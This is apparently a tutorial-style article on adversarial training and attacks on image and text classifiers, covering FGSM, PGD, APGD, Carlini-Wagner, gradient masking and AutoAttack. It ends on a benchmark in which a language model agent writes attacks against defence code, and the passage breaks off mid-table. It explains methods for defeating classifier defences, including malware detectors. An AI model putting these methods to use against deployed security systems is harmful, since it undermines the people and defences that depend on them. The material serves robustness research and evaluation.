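# Adversarial training as min-max and bilevel optimisation, and its relation to sharpness-aware minimisation

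## Adversarial examples and the idea of training on the worst case

Adversarial training is meant to stop small, deliberately harmful changes to a machine-learning model's inputs from changing its answers. Ordinary training lowers the model's average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training first searches for the most damaging change an attacker could make to each example, within a fixed limit, and then lowers the error on the changed examples. The attacker's optimisation problem is therefore nested inside the learner's. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that aims at better accuracy on ordinary data, has the same nested structure, but it searches for the worst-case change to the model's weights instead of its inputs.

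### Classifiers, losses and budgets

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. If there are only two classes, we can label them +1 and −1 and use a single score, where a positive score means +1. We write y for the correct class.

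Training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights θ. A tiny change in θ usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so the usual measure is the cross-entropy loss instead. A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. In the two-class case with score s, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)).

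The gradient of the loss lists the rate at which the loss changes as each variable increases. Training holds the input x fixed and moves the weights θ a small step against the gradient with respect to θ. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and move the pixels of x along the gradient of the same loss with respect to x.

The attacker also needs a limit, since otherwise they could replace the picture with a different one. Researchers usually set the limit with a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The inputs x + δ with δ of size at most ε form a norm ball around x, and ε is the attacker's budget. An adversarial example is an input changed within this budget so that the model gives a wrong answer.

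Clean accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy can be higher than the model's accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget, but not lower, because an attack may miss a harmful perturbation. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that the usual gradient-based attacks often stop at sub-optimal solutions, which makes models look more robust than they are.

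### How researchers found adversarial examples

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date research on adversarial examples to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter while keeping the message readable. Biggio and Roli object to the common account that the research began in 2014 with deep networks.

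Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) presented a general method for attacking non-linear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted online later. Their attacker starts with a malicious file that the detector catches and uses the gradient of the detector's score to change the file so that the score falls, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They tested this on 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, using counts of structural keywords as the input. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file. With the detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files, adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary). An attacker who did not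 know the detector's weights or training data, but could see how it labelled 100 files and trained a substitute on those labels, did only slightly worse.

Neural networks seemed much safer in the same experiment because the gradient search stalled far from the decision boundary, where their score was almost flat. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical benign files, the attack fooled the networks more often too.

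Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest perturbation, in ℓ2 norm, that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and they succeeded for every network and every sample they tried. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size. Depth was not the cause, since a linear classifier needed about as much distortion (0.062) as a network with two hidden layers (0.058).

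### Standard training and worst-case training

Robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up under the worst values of uncertain data, already had a form for this kind of problem. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, assumed that only the mean and covariance of each class were known and minimised the largest misclassification probability compatible with them. Globerson and Roweis, in *Nightmare at Test Time*, a paper of 2006, trained classifiers against the deletion of input features. For deep networks the standard statement is the one by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trace its ancestry back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Beside it stands the ordinary training problem:

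$$\text{standard training:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case training:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

D is the distribution of inputs and labels, 𝔼 is the average over D (in practice, over a finite training set), and ℓ(θ, x, y) is the loss on one example. The first line minimises the standard risk, which is the average loss. The second line minimises the worst-case risk, which is the average of the highest loss that any perturbation δ of size at most ε can cause on each example. For images, x + δ must also consist of valid pixel values.

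The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate perturbation δ for each example, with the full budget ε each time, and knows θ when choosing. Both lines use the same label y, which assumes that ε is too small for any allowed perturbation to change the correct label, for example by turning a 3 into a 7.

### A linear classifier, worked through

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. For example, with weights θ = (2, −1), an input x = (1, −0.5) whose correct class is y = +1 has a score of 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5, well above zero.

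Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most ε. A perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 2δ₁ − δ₂. The two features do not interact, so the attacker lowers the score most by decreasing the first by ε and increasing the second by ε. The score then falls by 2ε + ε = 3ε, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

| Budget ε | Worst input | Score | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
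| 0 | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The classifier is still right at ε = 0.5, where the score is 1.0, but it is wrong at ε = 1, where the score is −0.5. The score crosses zero at ε = 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

The same reasoning works for any number of features. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation is δ = −εy·sign(θ), which lowers the margin (y times the score) by exactly ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of θ. In both cases, the drop is ε times the "dual" norm of the weights, which is the most that a perturbation of unit size can change the score.

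Substituting the solution to the inner problem reduces worst-case training of a linear two-class model to a single minimisation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived the objective for the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖θ‖₁ − y·score)). This resembles the common practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, but the penalty is inside the logarithm and its effect fades once the margin is large.

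In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) gave the attacker one budget c to share among all the training points, whereas adversarial training gives each point its own budget. They proved that, when no flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary support-vector loss plus a penalty outside it, c times the dual norm of the weights. The standard penalised support vector machine therefore already minimises a worst-case loss. Xu and colleagues thought separate budgets too conservative because they allow every example to suffer its worst perturbation at once. However, an attacker who alters inputs one at a time after training can apply the worst perturbation to each of them.

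### Why many small weights add up

With only two features, the attack needs a large change of 0.83 in each. Much smaller changes are enough for an image, because it has many more inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose each value has a weight of size 0.01 and the attacker may change it by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The score can then fall by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9, which is more than twice the fall needed to bring a score of 2.5 to zero. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.015. With n weights of equal size, the largest possible change in the score grows in proportion to n, while the typical change from random noise grows only in proportion to the square root of n.

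Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the worst-case perturbation raised the error to 99%. Networks they trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits from a one-step attack, about the same as a network trained on neither noisy nor adversarial digits (89.4%). Training on adversarial digits reduced the error against the same attack to 17.9%.

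An adversarial example must change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same, so high dimension alone does not determine whether one exists. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the case in which the classifier and the true rule are both linear. An adversarial example then exists if x is farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's. One can also exist when x is closer to the true boundary, if the two boundaries differ enough in direction.

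Whether the same sum explains deep networks is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because designers make networks behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the literal version of that claim. Many networks are piecewise linear, and in its tests the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. A single linear piece therefore can't be the explanation, but small effects could still add up if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes.

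Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data instead. They perturbed training images slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them to a wrong class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a human, yet the new network did well on the original test set. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that do predict the class, and nothing in standard training discourages a network from using such patterns. I find this the more informative of the two experiments, but it does not rule out other causes, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

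### Why a deep network has no such formula

In the linear example, the attacker could treat each feature separately because changing it had the same effect everywhere. This is not true in a deep network. Its most common building block, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a perturbation to one feature can switch units on or off and alter the effect of changing other features.

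With just two such units, a full gradient step can overshoot the inputs that would be misclassified. Let the score be ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.05 = |x| − 0.05, and take x = 0.1 with correct class +1, so the score is 0.05. The gradient is positive, so a small step to the left lowers the score. But a full step of ε = 0.5 lands at x = −0.4, where the score is 0.35, further from misclassification than at the start. A step of 0.1 would have lowered the score to −0.05 and caused a misclassification.

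One could solve a linear problem for every pattern of active and inactive units, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so all known methods can take very long in the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm postpones deciding whether each unit is active and can often skip most of these decisions. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the algorithm was used to verify properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Image classifiers are usually far larger, and in practice adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with one gradient step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or several (projected gradient descent, PGD).

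### What a norm ball leaves out

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The worst-case formula assumes that the attacker wants any error, knows the weights, and can only add a small δ to an input that someone else supplied. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found roughly these assumptions in well over fifty papers on defences and asked which real attackers fit them. They could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable.

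Their examples are mostly mundane. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture. Spammers compose images from scratch, so there is no original that their images must stay close to.

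The norm is also a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but is usually a large change in any ℓp norm, so the ball excludes it. Images at equal ℓ2 distance from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously spoiled. The PDF experiment was closer to a real attack in this respect, because it only allowed keywords to be added, a rule that came from the file format.

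The norm ball is still useful for research. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes it as a toy game that has little relevance to most practical security but is valuable for its clarity, and that defenders have found extremely hard to win.

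## Algorithms that generate adversarial examples

A formula gives the worst perturbation for a linear classifier, but for a deep network the attacker has to search for it, usually by following the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. Adversarial training runs this kind of search inside the training loop, and researchers also use it to measure a finished model's robust accuracy. If the search is weak, the test overestimates robust accuracy, and training leaves the model vulnerable to the perturbations the search missed.

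### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as if it were linear around the input. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to x. For a small perturbation δ,

$$\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\approx\;\ell(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\delta$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible. As with a linear classifier, that means spending the full ℓ∞ budget on every pixel, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient:

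$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same argument gives a step of length ε along g itself. Either way, the attack needs only one gradient, which made it fast enough to use in training. It finds the true worst case for a two-class linear classifier, because the loss always rises as the margin falls. It was also effective on the deep networks of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed pixel values and raised a convolutional network's error to 87%. The network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

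A one-dimensional example shows how FGSM can fail. Suppose the attacker controls a single number δ between −0.3 and 0.3, and the loss, measured from its value at the unperturbed input, is δ − 5δ². The slope is 1 − 10δ, which equals 1 at the starting point δ = 0. If the slope stayed at 1, moving to δ = 0.3 would raise the loss by 0.3. FGSM makes that move, but the loss there is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, which is lower than at the start. A step of 0.1 reaches δ = 0.1, where the loss has its maximum of 0.05. The slope there is zero, so an attack that recomputes the gradient after each step stays at that point.

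### Several steps and random starts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection onto the allowed set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. Under an ℓ2 budget, it scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. The attack increases the loss, but its name includes "descent" because this is the same as descending the negative loss.

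More steps do not make up for a bad step size. With α = 0.2 in the one-dimensional example, δ moves from 0 to 0.2, where the slope is −1, then back to 0, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. The loss is zero at both points, so extra steps never increase it.

Attackers usually start from a random point in the ball and repeat the attack from several such points. Restarts can help because a network's loss can have many peaks, and different runs can end on different ones. They would gain nothing on the one-dimensional loss, which has a single peak. An input counts as broken if any run breaks it, so extra restarts can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

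How much random restarts lower a model's measured accuracy depends on how much the loss peaks differ in height. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it found were about as far apart as random points in the ball of allowed perturbations, yet their loss values were nearly the same. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much worse perturbations than PGD does, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

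The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked the CIFAR-10 network with a stronger set of methods and lowered its robust accuracy from the reported 47.0% to 44.0%. For many other defences, ordinary PGD overestimated robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. These errors had more to do with the loss and its gradients than with the number of restarts.

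### Finding the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD search for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget ε. An attack can instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, as Szegedy and colleagues did in their first experiments. This gives a distance for each input, which is more informative than whether an attack succeeds at one chosen ε.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the linear case, where the shortest route to the decision boundary is a straight line at right angles to it. If f is the score of a two-class model, that route is

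$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) gave the input (1, −0.5) a score of 2.5. The squared length of its weights is 5, so the formula gives δ = −0.5 × (2, −1) = (−1, 0.5). This moves the input a distance of about 1.12 to (0, 0), where the score is zero.

A network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly. At each step it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to the boundary of that approximation, stopping when the class changes. The steps often converge to a point on the network's boundary, so DeepFool finally lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. With more than two classes, each step estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class (the gap in scores divided by the length of the gap's gradient) and moves towards the nearest.

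On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's classifications with perturbations that averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length. FGSM needed 4.7% but was ten times as fast. Measuring Euclidean length favours DeepFool, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. The optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it also minimises Euclidean length. On one CIFAR-10 network, it found perturbations of nearly the same size as DeepFool's but took more than 50 seconds per image, against 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not claim that DeepFool's perturbations are the smallest possible, because a method that always moves to the nearest estimated boundary can miss a closer one elsewhere.

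They also noticed that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool a network on certain images, even with a very large ε. This may be because, as in the one-dimensional example, a longer step in a direction that was right only near the starting point can carry the input past the region of errors.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the change into the objective as a penalty. In the notation that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, use for it, the attacker solves

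$$\max_{x'}\; L(x', y) - \lambda\,\|x'-x\|_p$$

where L is a loss of the attacker's choice. A large λ keeps the change small but may leave the answer correct. The attack therefore solves the problem for many values of λ, raising λ after a success and lowering it after a failure, until it has bracketed the smallest change that works. This takes far more computation than PGD. In return it gives very small perturbations, and on ImageNet Carlini and Wagner could alter one network's answer by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

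### The choice of loss

An attacker wants the model to misclassify an input, and high cross-entropy loss is only a proxy for that. Suppose a model with three classes gives one perturbed input a probability of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of the others. The model classifies this input correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92. For a second perturbed input, the probabilities are 0.45 for the correct class, 0.55 for one wrong class and 0 for the other. The model misclassifies this input, but the loss is only −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80. Even an attacker who could maximise cross-entropy perfectly would therefore choose the first input over the second, and the attack would fail.

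The loss associated with Carlini and Wagner avoids this. Let z be the vector of class scores before the softmax. Their loss is the negative margin,

$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

which is positive exactly when some wrong class has the highest score. If an adversarial example exists within the budget, the highest value of this loss is positive. The BETA attack, used in training methods where the attacker and the defender have different losses, relies on the same property.

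Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which causes larger errors in practice. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where p is the vector of probabilities. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. On a computer it can vanish completely. If the correct score exceeds its only rival by 200, the rival's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move. Dividing both scores by 100 leaves a gap of 2 and a rival probability of 0.12, and the gradient becomes usable again. The division changes neither the model's answers nor its adversarial examples.

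Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. When they ran PGD on the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was useless. Rescaling the scores was enough to obtain a much more accurate result. They then proposed a loss that makes the rescaling unnecessary, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

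The numerator is the negative margin. The subscripts (1) and (3) in the denominator mark the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 8 and 2 and the first class is correct, the value is −2/8 = −0.25. Multiplying all three scores by 100 or adding 7 to each doesn't change this value, but the multiplication changes the negative margin from −2 to −200. Like the negative margin, DLR is positive only when the model is wrong.

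### Step sizes that adjust themselves

Auto-PGD (APGD), also by Croce and Hein, removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and checks its progress at fixed points, which in a run of 100 iterations come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the iterations since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far. A momentum term adds part of the previous move to the current one.

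In the one-dimensional example, ignoring momentum, halving the step size brings the loss close to its maximum of 0.05 without the user having to know that 0.1 is a good step. Steps of 0.6 and 0.3 do not improve on the starting point, but a step of 0.15 reaches a loss of 0.0375. The next two halvings reach δ = 0.075 and δ = 0.1125, with losses of 0.047 and 0.049.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. APGD was stronger than the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with DLR. The averages allow us to separate the effect of the step size from that of the loss:

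| Loss | Average robust accuracy, best overall PGD setting | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Negative margin | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Replacing PGD with APGD lowers the number by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while replacing cross-entropy with the negative margin or DLR loss lowers it by about 4 to 5 points. These two losses perform similarly on average, but on individual models the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

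The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because with a fixed step size the loss levels off early, often well below its maximum. An attack that keeps adjusting its step size can continue to improve. Liang and colleagues ran APGD for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 ImageNet images. APGD often found its best perturbation well after the usual limit of 100 iterations, and the number it needed varied greatly from image to image.

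### Search without gradients

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. The attacker can submit images and read the class scores but does not know the weights. The attack lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score (*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2024).

At each step, Square Attack picks a square patch of the image at random, changes its pixels by the full budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on, following a schedule that *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) sets out. The attack uses squares because convolutional networks process images in small contiguous regions. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier score-based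 attack. Transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial examples made for a different model, do not need the target model's scores.

Random search is weaker than gradient-based attacks on most networks, as expected, but it is useful because there are exceptions. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack, which uses random search, left 88.6% of the test digits correctly classified, while the gradient-based APGD left 90.6%. This result does not refute the conjecture about PGD, which covers only attackers that rely on gradients, but it does show that robustness to those attackers does not guarantee the same robustness to all attackers within the budget.

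### Masked gradients and false robustness

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for a given input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists within the budget, because the search may have missed it. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a lower bound requires a mathematical proof, as Carlini and Wagner point out. The two bounds are rarely close, but Croce and Hein report a case on MNIST where they are. A network trained for provable robustness had a verified accuracy of at least 93.32% under ε = 0.3, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these values.

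For most defences, researchers have only the upper bound, and it can be far too high. The usual cause is gradient masking, where the gradient is missing, random or misleading even though adversarial examples still exist. An early case was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced this drop to the very large scores that the trained network fed into its softmax. They reduced the scores, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the network to assign 96.4% of MNIST digits to a class they chose.

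*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Their designers claimed that they could withstand an attacker who knows the weights, but had not proved it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen. The accuracy of the six fell to between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, and the new attacks did not lower its 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

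The attacker's remedy depends on how the defence disrupts the gradient. Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the real operation when computing the model's answer, but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps. Other defences transform the image at random, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A third group runs a long optimisation loop on the image before classifying it, which makes gradients explode or vanish. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient bypasses the loop.

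Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that something is wrong with a test, such as a one-step attack beating one with many steps, an attacker without gradients beating one who has them, or random sampling finding adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. A larger perturbation budget should produce more errors, and an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero, since the attacker can then replace the whole image.

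By 2020 researchers tested nearly all new defences with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen such defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the field's three main conferences, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the published figure. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The original researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one. Others had maximised a loss whose highest value did not correspond to a wrong answer, so even a perfect search would have failed.

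One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which outputs are kept, so by design the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient is uninformative beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input. The network still had adversarial examples, and a search that ignores gradients could find them.

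Masked gradients can also spoil training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that added a component to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added component had weakened the attack used during training, so the model learned to resist only the weak attack. The inner attack also fails in catastrophic overfitting, where a model trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones.

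### The same answers with more apparent robustness

Extreme miscalibration demonstrates false robustness clearly because it can make a model look robust without changing any of its answers. A model is miscalibrated when its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied text classifiers, which are attacked by swapping words or characters. They took a normally trained model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and divided its scores by a very small number, which pushed nearly all its probabilities to 0 or 1. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%.

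| Attack | Accuracy under attack, original confidence | Accuracy under attack, extreme confidence |
|---|---|---|
| BAE (swaps words) | 31.4% | 37.7% |
| TextFooler (swaps words) | 17.8% | 54.4% |
| PWWS (swaps words) | 20.4% | 59.3% |
| DeepWordBug (alters characters) | 20.1% | 65.6% |

Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which score is highest, so the two models give the same answer to every text and have the same adversarial examples. The apparent gain comes entirely from a weaker search. The probabilities barely move, so the search can no longer use them to identify which edits bring it closer to an error.

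This can happen unintentionally. Raina and colleagues found that one adversarial training method made its models extremely overconfident because it normalised the gradients during training. When they added the same normalisation to ordinary training, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. They report that most such gains disappear once the tester recalibrates the model, and recommend recalibrating in every evaluation. These results are for text models, but the CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients failed in much the same way.

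### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to notice such problems case by case. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps from one starting point.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
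- FAB, a relative of DeepFool that looks for the smallest perturbation through repeated linear approximations, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The attacks differ by design, because a defence that stops one may not stop another. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers and measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those 13. For the one exception, the published figure was 0.03 points lower than theirs and came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. They also tested nine settings of randomised defences, averaging gradients over 20 draws, and found drops of more than 10 points in seven.

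Five of the deterministic models show how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack. All entries are percentages of test images classified correctly. The last row is a model by Pang and colleagues, trained with a substitute for the usual cross-entropy loss.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
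| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient attacks agreed to within half a percentage point. On Pang's model, APGD with cross-entropy indicated almost perfect robustness when there was none. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%. Athalye and colleagues list better results from a gradient-free attack than from a gradient-based one as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Targeted APGD with DLR was the most dependable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best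 of the four, whereas APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it finds the worst case. Liang and colleagues found that its searches can stop too early even on ordinary networks. It also covers only ℓp budgets, because projection onto the allowed set is hard for most other measures of distance. Liang and colleagues built an alternative on a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. Their method handles most distances that have a derivative almost everywhere, and it checks whether a solution respects the budget and is close to a stationary point (one where small moves no longer improve the loss). This check lets a tester see which searches stopped too early, but it cannot certify a global maximum.

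A fixed set of attacks is least reliable when a defence includes something the attacks' designers did not foresee, such as a detector that rejects suspicious inputs or a processing step with no derivative. The tester must then identify which part of the defence matters, write a loss that captures a real failure, and obtain a usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

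### Automating adaptive attacks

That conclusion applied to fixed procedures. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether a language model can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of image defences from 46 papers, plus 24 defences from a teaching course that were rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, usually 8/255 per pixel, and must return perturbed images. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

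The agent worked in the order a human researcher would. It first had to get the defence running, then make it differentiable, then try FGSM, and finally extend FGSM to an attack with many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code, progressed as follows:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Running the defence on an image | 31 |
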